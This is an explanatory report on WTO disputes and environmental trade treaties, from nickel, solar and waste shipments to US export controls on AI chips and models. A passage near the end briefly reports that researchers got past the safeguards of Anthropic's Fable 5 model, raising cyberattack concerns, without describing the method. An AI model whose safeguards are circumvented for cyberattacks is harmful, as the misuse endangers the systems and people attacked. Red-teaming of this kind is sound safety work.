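Indonesia argued that it faced a critical shortage of an essential product and that its nickel export ban helped to enforce its mining laws. Tempo's *Indonesia to Lodge Appeal after Losing WTO Dispute on Nickel Export Ban* (2022) reports that these arguments relied on Indonesia's limited reserves and on good mining practice. The panel rejected both arguments in November 2022. Indonesia did not defend the ban as conservation under paragraph (g), which would have been difficult because it wanted its own smelters to use more ore.

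President Joko Widodo was open about the ban's economic purpose. He told an investment event that losing at the WTO was "okay" and that he had ordered an appeal, according to Creamer Media's *WTO backs EU in nickel dispute, Indonesia plans appeal*. The Jakarta Post's *Will Indonesia's appeal of WTO nickel dispute fall into a void* (2022) reported that he intended to extend the policy to other raw materials whatever the WTO decided. Indonesia banned exports of bauxite ore in June 2023. LPEM (2022), a University of Indonesia research institute, thought the appeal fit a constitutional mandate to add value to natural resources, but said the government needed more convincing legal arguments. Indonesia has been able to keep the ban because there is no Appellate Body to hear the appeal.

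The ban succeeded as industrial policy, at least in scale. The US Geological Survey estimates that Indonesia's mines produced about 200,000 tonnes of nickel in 2016 and 2.2 million in 2024, well over half of the world's output. The government says that exports of nickel products rose from about $1 billion before the ban to more than $30 billion in 2022. The Indonesian economist Faisal Basri objected that Chinese companies owned most of the smelters, paid little tax and kept most of the profit. The export figure also doesn't subtract what Indonesia pays for imported equipment and foreign capital.

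The ban had the opposite effect to its stated aim of conservation. Mining grew about elevenfold, so the limited reserve will run out sooner. Companies have cleared forest for mines, and many smelters run on new coal-fired power stations. Indonesia could have slowed extraction by capping the amount of ore that all smelters could buy, but that would also have slowed smelter construction.

The ban also helped the Philippines become the main exporter of nickel ore. In 2025 the Philippine Congress considered a similar export ban but dropped the idea.

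### India's solar cells

India launched a national programme for solar power in 2010 and signed long-term contracts to buy the electricity. Under some of these contracts, developers had to use cells and modules made in India. The United States complained in 2013 and won before the panel and, in September 2016, before the Appellate Body.

India first argued that the rule counted as government procurement, which the GATT exempts from national treatment. But the Indian government was buying electricity, not solar cells. According to Third World Network, the United States said the exemption does not apply when a government buys one product and discriminates against a wholly different one.

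India also relied on Article XX(j), which covers measures essential to acquiring or distributing "products in general or local short supply". Governments had meant this clause to last three years, to deal with shortages after the Second World War. White & Case, a law firm, notes that nobody had used it as a defence at the WTO before. India said that solar cells were in short supply because its own factories could not make enough.

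Suppose Suran wants 1,000 solar panels this year. Its only factory can make 100 at $150 each, and foreign suppliers will sell any number at $100. On India's reading, Suran has a shortage of 900 panels. The Appellate Body counted supply from all sources, so on its reading there is no shortage, because Suran can import the other 900. A rule requiring every panel to be made locally would leave Suran with only 100, creating the shortage it is supposed to relieve. A government that claims short supply also has to prove it, as Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Rules Against India's Domestic Content Requirements for Solar Products* explains.

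India's more serious concern was that relying on imports would leave its solar programme exposed if foreign suppliers stopped selling. That concern is more reasonable now that China makes more than four-fifths of the world's panels. The judges accepted that the reliability of foreign supply could matter, but found that India had not shown it was short of cells.

India's third argument relied on the texts that developing countries had won at Rio. Article XX(d) excuses measures needed to enforce a country's laws, and India said its local-content rule helped it meet its duties under the UN climate convention and the Rio Declaration, as well as its own electricity and climate policies. The Appellate Body found that the international texts were not automatically law in India and that most of the domestic texts set goals rather than requirements. White & Case thinks it is virtually impossible to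 show that local-content rules are needed to comply with such general provisions.

In its legal defences, India also avoided the weakest point in its climate case, which is that an Indian panel cuts no more emissions than an imported one of the same quality. At the prices in the example, $1.5 million buys 15,000 foreign panels or 10,000 local ones. Karttunen and Moore, a trade lawyer and an economist, argue that the Appellate Body was right on both the law and the economics. A government could answer that local jobs keep voters in favour of solar power, or that its factories will make panels more cheaply with practice. But India would have had to prove this, and Article XX does not list industrial development as an aim.

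US Trade Representative Michael Froman said that American solar exports to India had fallen by more than 90 per cent since India introduced the rules in 2011 (BloombergQuint, *India Loses WTO Appeal in US Solar Dispute*, 2016). The fall is weak evidence of the rules' effect, because panel prices collapsed and Chinese manufacturers were taking over the world market in the same years, and many Indian projects could still import panels.

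### The mirror cases

A week before it lost the appeal, India filed its own complaint against renewable energy programmes in eight American states. Some of the programmes paid more for solar power generated with equipment made in the state. The panel found in June 2019 that ten of the measures treated imports less favourably than local products. The United States appealed, and the Appellate Body lost its quorum before it could rule.

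In June 2023, as Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Washington, the two governments settled six WTO disputes, including both solar cases. India also agreed to remove extra duties on American products such as almonds, apples and lentils. Both governments were still supporting local manufacturing. India had imposed a 40 per cent duty on imported solar modules in April 2022, and the United States had just adopted much larger incentives than the ones India had challenged.

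The disputed bonus tax credits were in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and this time China complained. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), published by the South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, explains that most clean-energy projects qualified if American components made up a minimum share of their manufactured products. That share was 40 per cent before 2025 and was to rise to 55 per cent by 2027. China had also challenged the tax credit for electric cars, but dropped that claim after Congress repealed the credit, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law*.

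The panel ruled for China on 30 January 2026. The United States had invoked the public morals exception in Article XX(a), but the defence failed (*Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, 2026). ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* contrasts this moral argument with the law's legislative record, which described the aim as industrial competitiveness. In its nickel case, Indonesia had also given one reason in public and another in its legal defence.

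The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus credits by 1 October 2026. China praised the ruling as objective and fair, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, so the recommendation is not binding. USTR (2026) said the government would "always take necessary measures to support U.S. jobs".

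China has brought a similar complaint against India's incentives for batteries and electric vehicles, which reward companies for making a larger share of each product in India. The WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that members set up a panel at the same meeting where the chair announced the American appeal. Colombia, Indonesia, Thailand and Türkiye were among the third parties. Indonesia also ties support for electric cars to local content, so it has a reason to hope that India wins, although third parties don't have to take a side.

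### Hypocrisy or a claim to policy space?

In most of these cases the government favoured its own producers or partners in ways its stated aim did not require. Mosquitoes breed as easily in tyres from Uruguay as in tyres from Germany, and ore is depleted whether it is smelted in Indonesia or Finland. Rich countries have lost for the same reason, including the United States over gasoline and the EU over the administration of its palm oil rules. China's export duties are a partial exception, because the Appellate Body rejected them on China's accession terms alone. But the panels in both minerals cases also found that the duties would not have met the conditions of Article XX.

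The cases therefore give little support to the view that the judges applied Article XX more strictly to developing countries. They do show a bias in the list of exceptions itself, which covers animals, morals, prison labour and exhaustible resources, but not a poor country's wish to stop exporting raw ore. The GATT has a separate article on help for new industries in developing countries, but its conditions are demanding and governments have hardly used it. A government that wants to promote its industry therefore has a reason to claim an environmental aim, just as a rich government that wants to protect its producers does.

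The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against India over solar power. In the same month, India was defending its own local-content rule in Geneva and attacking American ones. The United States was defending its rules and attacking India's, so the charge applies equally to it. China defended export limits that favoured its own factories and now objects to other countries' measures that favour their factories.

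The developing countries have, however, been consistent in objecting to other countries imposing environmental policies on them. Mexico, India and Malaysia objected to embargoes that depended on how foreign crews fished. Brazil's tyre ban concerned waste in Brazil, and India's rule concerned power stations in India. None of the measures in the first table required another country to change its environmental policy. A government that holds that every country may regulate its own territory can oppose the shrimp embargo and defend the tyre ban without contradiction.

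Some developing countries argue more broadly that poorer countries need "policy space", meaning freedom to use tools that the WTO forbids. In 2023 the African countries at the WTO asked for changes to its rules on subsidies, local content and technology so that they could industrialise. This argument is openly about industrialisation and does not depend on proving any benefit to the environment. But it is of little use in a dispute between two developing countries. Uruguay, whose tyre retreaders needed Brazil's market, and China, whose battery makers want India's, both went to tribunals.

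Naidu argues that the members calling most loudly for new rules on other countries' subsidies have been willing to break the existing ones. Governments' responses to losing disputes support her criticism. Brazil and China changed the measures they had lost over, while the Appellate Body could still make a ruling final. Indonesia and the United States have kept theirs by appealing to the Appellate Body when it has no judges. The American appeal also makes it harder for the United States to object the next time a developing country does the same.

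## When have developing countries asked for environmental trade restrictions?

Brazil's tyre ban was one government's decision about its own waste, but many developing countries have also pressed for treaties that restrict trade on environmental grounds. Several rich exporters have resisted them. The main treaties cover hazardous waste and living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds and grain.

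| Agreement | Adopted | Took effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention | 1989 | 1992 | Requires the importing government's consent to shipments of hazardous waste |
| Bamako Convention | 1991 | 1998 | Bans imports of hazardous waste into Africa |
| Ban Amendment to the Basel Convention | 1995 | 2019 | Bans exports of hazardous waste from mostly rich countries to the rest |
| Cartagena Protocol | 2000 | 2003 | Requires consent to the first shipment of a modified seed |
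| Basel plastics amendments | 2019 | 2021 | Extend the consent rule to most mixed or dirty plastic waste |
| Basel e-waste amendments | 2022 | 2025 | Extend the consent rule to all electronic waste |

### The drums at Koko

In June 1988 Nigerian newspapers reported that someone had been dumping Italian industrial waste in the small port of Koko. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Bamako Convention* puts the total at more than 2,000 drums, sacks and containers. A local man had rented out his yard for storage, reportedly for about $100 a month. Nigeria detained an Italian ship, and Italy had to take the waste back. Olsen and Princen's *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South* describes the affair as a catalyst for the negotiations that led to the Basel Convention.

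Okafor-Yarwood (2020) traces this trade to stricter environmental rules in the United States and Europe, which made disposal expensive there and led waste brokers to look for cheaper places. Officials in indebted countries sometimes accepted money for permission to dump. In 1988 Guinea-Bissau considered taking foreign waste for a reported $600 million, several times its yearly national income, but backed out.

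African governments therefore went to the final talks in Basel in March 1989 wanting a ban on waste exports from rich countries to poor ones. The talks ran by consensus, and the United States and some other developed countries blocked every version of the ban, according to *Country Status*, a record kept by the American campaign group Basel Action Network. The African Group walked out, refused to sign and said it would write its own treaty. The boycott did not last, and in March 1991 Nigeria became the first African state to join the Basel Convention.

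### Prior informed consent, step by step

The 1989 convention relied on prior informed consent instead of a ban. Suppose a company in Norland wants to send used car batteries to a recycling plant in Suran. Under the text in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*:

1. Norland's authorities notify Suran's in writing, or make the company do so, and describe the waste and its likely effects. Any country the batteries will pass through gets the same notice.
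2. Suran replies in writing. It may consent, consent with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. Norland holds the batteries back until it has confirmation of Suran's consent and of a contract that obliges the plant to treat them safely. Transit countries have 60 days to answer, and normally have to consent too.
4. A document travels with the batteries, and the plant reports when it has received them and when it has finished treating them.
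5. If the plant cannot carry out the contract, Norland must see that the company takes the batteries back, normally within 90 days.

Suran can also skip the procedure by banning such imports altogether, and other parties must then refuse to export to it. Even if Suran wants a shipment, Norland must refuse to send it if it has reason to believe that the plant will not handle it safely.

How well the procedure protects a country depends on its officials. A ministry without a laboratory cannot check what is in a drum, and a corrupt one can sell its consent. *Toxic Waste Trade Ban Firms Up* (Raghavan, 1995) reports that traders mislabelled waste, and that both companies involved had often vanished by the time the importing country found out. By then, over 100 countries had banned hazardous waste imports, but many still wanted exporting countries to be required to police their own ports, as rich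 countries demand of the countries that narcotics come from.

### Africa's own ban

In January 1991 African states adopted the Bamako Convention. Its text (University of Oslo, *Bamako Convention on the Ban of the Import into Africa*, 1991) requires parties to ban imports of hazardous waste into Africa "for any reason", including recycling, and to treat such imports as a crime. Unlike the Basel Convention, it covers radioactive waste. Each government must also appoint a national "Dumpwatch". African countries may still trade waste with one another under a consent procedure like Basel's.

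The convention took seven years to enter into force, and its parties did not hold their second conference until January 2018. Basel Action Network lists 28 parties, about half of Africa's countries. Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa are not parties, though all four have accepted the Ban Amendment.

### Why the Ban Amendment took 24 years

The campaign for an export ban continued inside the Basel Convention. *The Basel Ban* (Puckett, 1997), a campaigner's account, credits the developing countries' Group of 77 and China with leading the decision of March 1994. It banned exports of hazardous waste from OECD members to other countries, immediately for disposal and from the end of 1997 for recycling. Opponents said the decision was not legally binding, so in September 1995 the parties adopted it as an amendment to the convention.

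The amendment nearly failed on procedure. The chairman, Bakary Kante of Senegal, declared the draft adopted before anyone had read it out. Japan protested, and asked how the secretariat expected to receive voluntary funds if it behaved like this. Kante apologised, let delegations record their reservations, and told them that the interpreters were about to leave. Nobody then objected. The United States and Australia had been lobbying against the amendment, partly by arguing that it might break WTO rules, because it banned waste exports from rich countries to poor ones but still let poor countries trade the same waste with each other. Rich exporters were using trade law against an environmental measure that most developing countries wanted.

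The amendment then stalled in a dispute over how many ratifications it needed. Under the convention, an amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the parties "who accepted them" have ratified it. Some governments counted the parties of 1995, but the United Nations' legal office counted current parties, so the threshold rose as more countries joined. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 June 2008* (2008) gives 170 parties and 63 ratifications, which left the ban 65 short of the 128 it needed on the legal office's reading. By October 2011, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 October 2011* (2011), there were 178 parties and 71 ratifications, which left it 63 short on the same reading.

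Indonesia and Switzerland brokered a settlement at the 2011 meeting in Cartagena, Colombia. Only ratifications by countries that had been parties in 1995 would count, and 17 more were needed. Croatia supplied the last one in September 2019, and the amendment took effect on 5 December.

The Ban Amendment has limited reach. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* explains that it binds only parties that have accepted it, and that the duty falls on exporting states. After the 1995 meeting, Greenpeace named Australia, the United States, New Zealand, Canada, India and South Korea as the governments that had tried to stop the ban. Neither those six nor Japan had ratified it by April 2026. Most of the exporters it binds are European, and the European Union had already put the ban into its own law in the 1990s.

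### Plastics, electronics and the evidence on shipments

Developing countries have had quicker success extending the consent rule. In May 2019 the parties brought most mixed and contaminated plastic waste under it. Norway proposed the change, but Asian importers made it urgent. China, until then the largest buyer, had closed its market in 2018, and the waste had moved to Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and India. The Wire reports that India's plastic waste imports quadrupled in 2017–18 through an exemption for special economic zones, which the government ended in March 2019. In 2022 the parties accepted a proposal from Ghana and Switzerland to extend the rule to all electronic waste, hazardous or not. The Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments* confirms that this took effect in January 2025.

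The evidence that these treaties reduced shipments is weak. Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson (2014) used two decades of data to compare waste trade between pairs of countries before and after they joined the Basel Convention, and found almost no sign that joining reduced the trade. Their customs data do not clearly separate hazardous waste from harmless scrap, so they could miss a fall in the worst shipments. World trade in plastic waste has roughly halved since 2017, but China's ban explains much of that, and most of the fall came before the plastics amendments took effect. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that in 2022 about 3.3 million tonnes of used electronics moved from richer to poorer countries without controls or documents.

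Illegal dumping also continued. In 2006 contractors spread toxic sludge from the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura, around Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, and tens of thousands of people sought medical care. Côte d'Ivoire belonged to both conventions. Two years later the president of the Basel conference said that illegal traffic showed no sign of decreasing. Nobody knows how much waste would have moved without the treaties, so this doesn't prove that they failed. But a legal ban has not solved the problem that African governments described in 1989, that traders lied and officials could not stop them.

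### Modified seeds and the Miami Group

Negotiations on living modified organisms began in 1996 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Most developing countries had no law on modified crops and feared becoming a testing ground for them. They negotiated as the Like-Minded Group, with Ethiopia's Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher as spokesman. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay left their usual allies and joined the United States, Canada and Australia in the Miami Group. Its members exported grain and seed, and Argentina's farmers had been planting modified soy since 1996. The Miami Group argued that a loose rule on precaution would let importers disguise protectionism as caution. Some developing countries were therefore making the charge of green protectionism against a rule that most others wanted.

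Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal in January 2000, after talks in Cartagena collapsed in February 1999. Its central procedure is advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as a new maize seed, the exporter notifies the importing country. That country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and decides within 270, based on a risk assessment that it can make the exporter carry out or pay for. A failure to reply does not count as consent. Later shipments of the same seed for the same use do not normally need the procedure, whereas the Basel Convention's procedure covers every shipment of waste.

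The Miami Group's main gain was to keep grain for food, animal feed and processing out of this procedure, although grain made up most of the trade. A government that approves a modified crop for its own market only has to announce the approval on a shared database within 15 days, and importing countries may then restrict the crop under their own laws. Each cargo's papers must include a statement that it "may contain" modified organisms.

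The Like-Minded Group and the EU got the precautionary clause into the protocol. It lets an importing country refuse an organism even when the extent of possible harm is scientifically uncertain. The WTO's food-safety agreement also lets governments act on incomplete evidence, but only provisionally, and they must look for better evidence and review the decision within a reasonable time. The protocol doesn't require this, though an exporter with new evidence can ask for a review.

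Governments could not agree which treaty should prevail in a conflict, so they included both positions in the preamble. It says that the protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements, but also that this is not intended to subordinate the protocol to them. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays in approving modified crops, a WTO panel decided in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the complainants had not joined it. Uruguay is the only member of the Miami Group that has joined since.

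### What separates these rules from the ones developing countries fought?

One explanation is that in these cases the importer is protecting itself. Nigeria was trying to keep toxic waste out of Koko, while the American shrimp embargo was meant to change how Indian crews fished. This explanation fits the consent rules, Bamako and Cartagena well. It fits the Ban Amendment badly, because any country could already refuse waste, and the amendment only takes away a government's option to accept it.

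India objected to this loss of choice. Down To Earth's *Recycled rows* (1995) quotes the Indian delegate K. K. Bakshi as saying that India was "not against trade in recyclables" but opposed exports for dumping. Other Indian officials told Raghavan that they favoured the ban but wanted it to exempt harmless scrap, because otherwise Indian industry would have to buy newly mined metal from OECD countries at a higher price. Business Standard's *Battle Of The Scrapheap* (1997) gives India's lead production for 1996–97 as 40,926 tonnes from recyclers and 28,812 from ore, so recyclers supplied 59 per cent, some of it from imported scrap.

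Indian manufacturers went further and suspected a plan to deny poor countries cheap raw material. They were paying about $700 a tonne for zinc ash when European buyers paid $475. If the ban stopped Indian firms from buying, European recyclers could buy at the lower price and sell the finished metal back to India, much as China's export duties favoured Chinese factories. This is a coherent account of who could gain, but the recycling industry and the International Chamber of Commerce opposed or regretted the ban, which counts against the idea of a plan. The parties also partly addressed the complaint by moving zinc ash to a list of wastes that the ban does not cover, though lead-acid batteries stayed on the hazardous list.

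A second explanation is that governments agreed these rules together, as Rio's Principle 12 prefers. India did not block the consensus in 1995, and in July 1998 its environment minister told parliament that it was taking steps to ratify the amendment, according to Rajya Sabha's *Ratification of amendment to the Basel Ban* (1998), but it never has. The amendment still stops an Indian smelter from buying European batteries, because the duty falls on the seller's government. For that smelter, a multilateral ban works much like a unilateral one. India's complaint also resembles the one that succeeded in the shrimp case, since the ban restricts exporters according to membership of the OECD and the EU and ignores whether a particular country can recycle safely. In 1998, India Environment Portal's *The way of all waste* reports, Israel, Monaco and Slovenia asked to join the list of restricted exporters,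 two of them to supply their recyclers, and developing countries refused for fear that one exemption would lead to another.

The third explanation, that richer exporters bear the cost, holds for companies that would otherwise have dumped waste cheaply, but not for importing countries with a recycling industry. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan break up most of the world's scrapped ships, which contain asbestos and other hazardous materials, and none of them has ratified the ban. The Philippines hasn't ratified it either, although it sent 69 containers of rubbish back to Canada in 2019. Cost also explains Argentina's position on genetically modified crops, since its farmers would have paid for delays at foreign ports.

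The countries' interests therefore predict their positions better than any principle about trade. Business Standard expected Malaysia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Kenya and Nigeria to resist the ban because they lacked metal ores. Malaysia, Kenya and Nigeria later ratified it, so needing scrap did not always decide a country's position. Nigeria's experience of dumping may have mattered more. India's position depends on the type of waste. In 2008 it told the Basel conference that it supported "free movement of recyclable scrap metal", according to campaigners quoted in Oneindia's *NGOs flay India's stand at UN conference on hazardous waste* (2008). An Indian official told The Hindu that in 2019 India and Nigeria were the only countries to strongly oppose EU-backed guidelines that they thought would weaken controls on electronic waste.

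Developing countries agree most on the importing government's right to know what is being shipped to it and to refuse the shipment. They disagree about whether exporting countries should ban such shipments. Governments that trust their own inspectors, or have an industry that needs the goods, prefer to decide case by case. Governments that have seen their consent bought or evaded have more reason to want an export ban.

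## Who has objected to AI chip and model restrictions, and on what grounds?

The waste treaties let poor countries refuse goods that richer ones wanted to send them. With advanced AI, by contrast, many governments want to buy, and the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and many of the leading models, decides who can. It does this through export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technology can go to foreigners. It has applied them to chips since 2022. In January 2025 it also issued controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and for 18 days in June 2026 it restricted the use of two finished models.

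### Chips for China

The American controls on China date from October 2022. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's client alert, officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looked for points in the supply chain where the United States and its allies had a large lead, and set controls on four of them: advanced chips, chipmaking machines, parts for those machines, and design software. Their main stated reason was China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance. A year later BIS tightened the rules and extended the licence requirement for the best chips to about forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, because it feared that chips sold there would reach China.

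Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American software or machinery. If Suran opens a chip factory that uses American machines, the factory may need an American licence to sell to China, even if Suran's law allows the sales. If it sells without one, it could lose its supply of machines.

China requested consultations at the WTO over US chip export controls on 12 December 2022 (DS615). USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions China cited, including GATT Article XI, under which China had lost the case over its own rare earth quotas. China also cited the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, since American firms could still sell the same chips to other countries.

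Kanth's *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (2022) reports that China called the US chip controls "trade protectionism in nature". China had also argued in a WTO council that the foreign direct product rule dictated export policy to other members and trespassed on their sovereign rights. The United States replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022).

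The case never reached a panel, and China probably had little to gain from one. Three days before China filed, a panel had rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the United States kept the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeal.

Few governments took an interest in the case. USTR records two requests to join the consultations, from Russia and Taiwan. The United States refused Russia, citing its invasion of Ukraine, and accepted Taiwan, whose firms earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. Taiwan said it did not intend to support China's complaint (Taipei Times, 2023). More than 25 countries had declared an interest in Mexico's tuna case, but they did so at the panel stage, when joining is easier, so the difference is only weak evidence that governments were indifferent to China's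 case.

Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip machinery, agreed in early 2023 to adopt curbs similar to those of the United States. In April, China asked all three governments at the WTO to confirm the agreement and notify members of it, the Taipei Times reported.

### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion that applied worldwide. Officials believed that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries abroad and renting computing power in foreign data centres. The framework sorted countries into three tiers, which Gibson Dunn describes, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in the middle tier.

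| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | Almost no limits | Almost no limits |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Israel | A national cap | Only for companies based in tier 1, in secure facilities |
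| 3 | China, Russia and about twenty others, including Iran, Cambodia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe | Licences normally refused | None |

No African, Latin American or Gulf country was in the first tier. The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

BIS measured the chip caps in units of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800 units. A company in the second tier could import 26.9 million units a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without drawing on its country's allowance. That allowance was 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that bought chips with twice the performance would have reached the cap with about 25,000.

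Under separate rules, an approved American cloud company could place up to a quarter of its computing power outside the first tier and up to 7 per cent in any single second-tier country. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's national allowance. The framework therefore restricted who could own computing power in a developing country at least as much as how much the country could host.

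The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. In June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown still described the government's policy as not enforcing the rule, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

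### Licences by negotiation

Washington then dealt with buyers one at a time. The UAE was among the first to secure more chips, as part of an agreement on an AI campus, according to Mallesons' *Trump administration's AI export shake-up* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

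China also obtained some access. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for stronger chips case by case, and the government imposed a 25 per cent tariff on these chips, most of them made in Taiwan, when they enter the United States for testing before going on to China. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes this as a new strategy to keep the American lead in computing power while letting American companies expand their sales abroad. The Chinese government, which had complained to the WTO about the loss of American chips, discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

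### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations working on cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards, and it was worried that people could do the same and use the model for cyberattacks. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to ThePrint's *Days after launch, Anthropic flagship AI models pulled off after US order* (2026).

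Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about weaknesses, and joint research.

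The directive was legally unusual. Mayer Brown explains that the 2025 framework had covered model weights, whereas the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied much more widely, including to Canadians and Kenyans. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

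Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the risk justified the measure, because the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the demonstration the company had seen found only minor software flaws and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its view in an open letter. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

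Two independent trackers recorded the directive as a trade restriction. Digital Policy Alert classifies it as an export ban, and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) rates it "certainly harmful" to trade. These labels describe the directive's effect on foreign customers and do not show that the government meant to favour American customers.

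### Firms and commentators

The companies that objected were mostly American sellers. A news report reposted by the blog ktemoc (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that the diffusion framework "would do nothing to enhance US security". John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that officials had rushed out the framework without meaningful input from industry and that it would cede markets to rivals. These firms stood to lose sales, so their interests matched those of buyers in the second tier. In the environmental cases, by contrast, domestic producers had often wanted the barrier.

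Anthropic objected to the procedure, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Exporters shut out under the American shrimp law had made a similar complaint, since they too received no written reasons.

Commentators in the importing countries wrote more about dependence than about protectionism. *Computational Resource Control*, from India's government-funded defence institute, IDSA, concluded that second-tier countries would have to align their export policies with Washington's to get more computing power. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argued that the framework's tiers would have drawn talent and investment away from India. After the June directive, the Indian investor Aakrit Vaish said it changed how Indians should think about sovereign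 AI, meaning systems a country controls itself. The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India*, which quotes him, adds that India accounts for 5.8 per cent of use of Anthropic's Claude.ai, second only to the United States.

European politicians made the same point. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", Bracy reports. Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing.

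*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, describes access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. They think most states cannot afford to train such models themselves, because the cost of the leading ones multiplies by two to three and a half each year. They recommend guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, had warned that chip caps would push second-tier countries towards them.

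### What governments said, and what they signed

Among the governments covered here, only China called the chip controls protectionism. In January 2025, the European Commission said it was concerned about the framework, which left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the first tier. It argued that selling chips to them was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

India has denounced CBAM as unfair in several forums, but it said much less about chip restrictions. Official sources told the Press Trust of India only that the government was evaluating the impact, according to Rediff Money's *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises a discussion at a conference held jointly with India's foreign ministry, where the predominant view was that the US chip framework would limit how much AI infrastructure American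 companies could build in India. The complaint was about access, and the remedy was a technology programme that India and the United States had launched that February. A year later the two governments announced a trade framework that promised more trade in AI processors, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains.

Malaysia had taken the United States to the WTO over shrimp and the EU over palm oil. In response to US restrictions on AI chip exports, its deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, chose instead to "wait and see" and to approach the incoming administration (Bernama, *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres*, 2025). He later admitted that the restrictions would make it harder to develop data centres (Free Malaysia Today, *US restrictions on AI chip exports to affect data centre development*, 2025). He also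 asked American companies in Malaysia to take their objections to Washington (The Star, *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres*, 2025).

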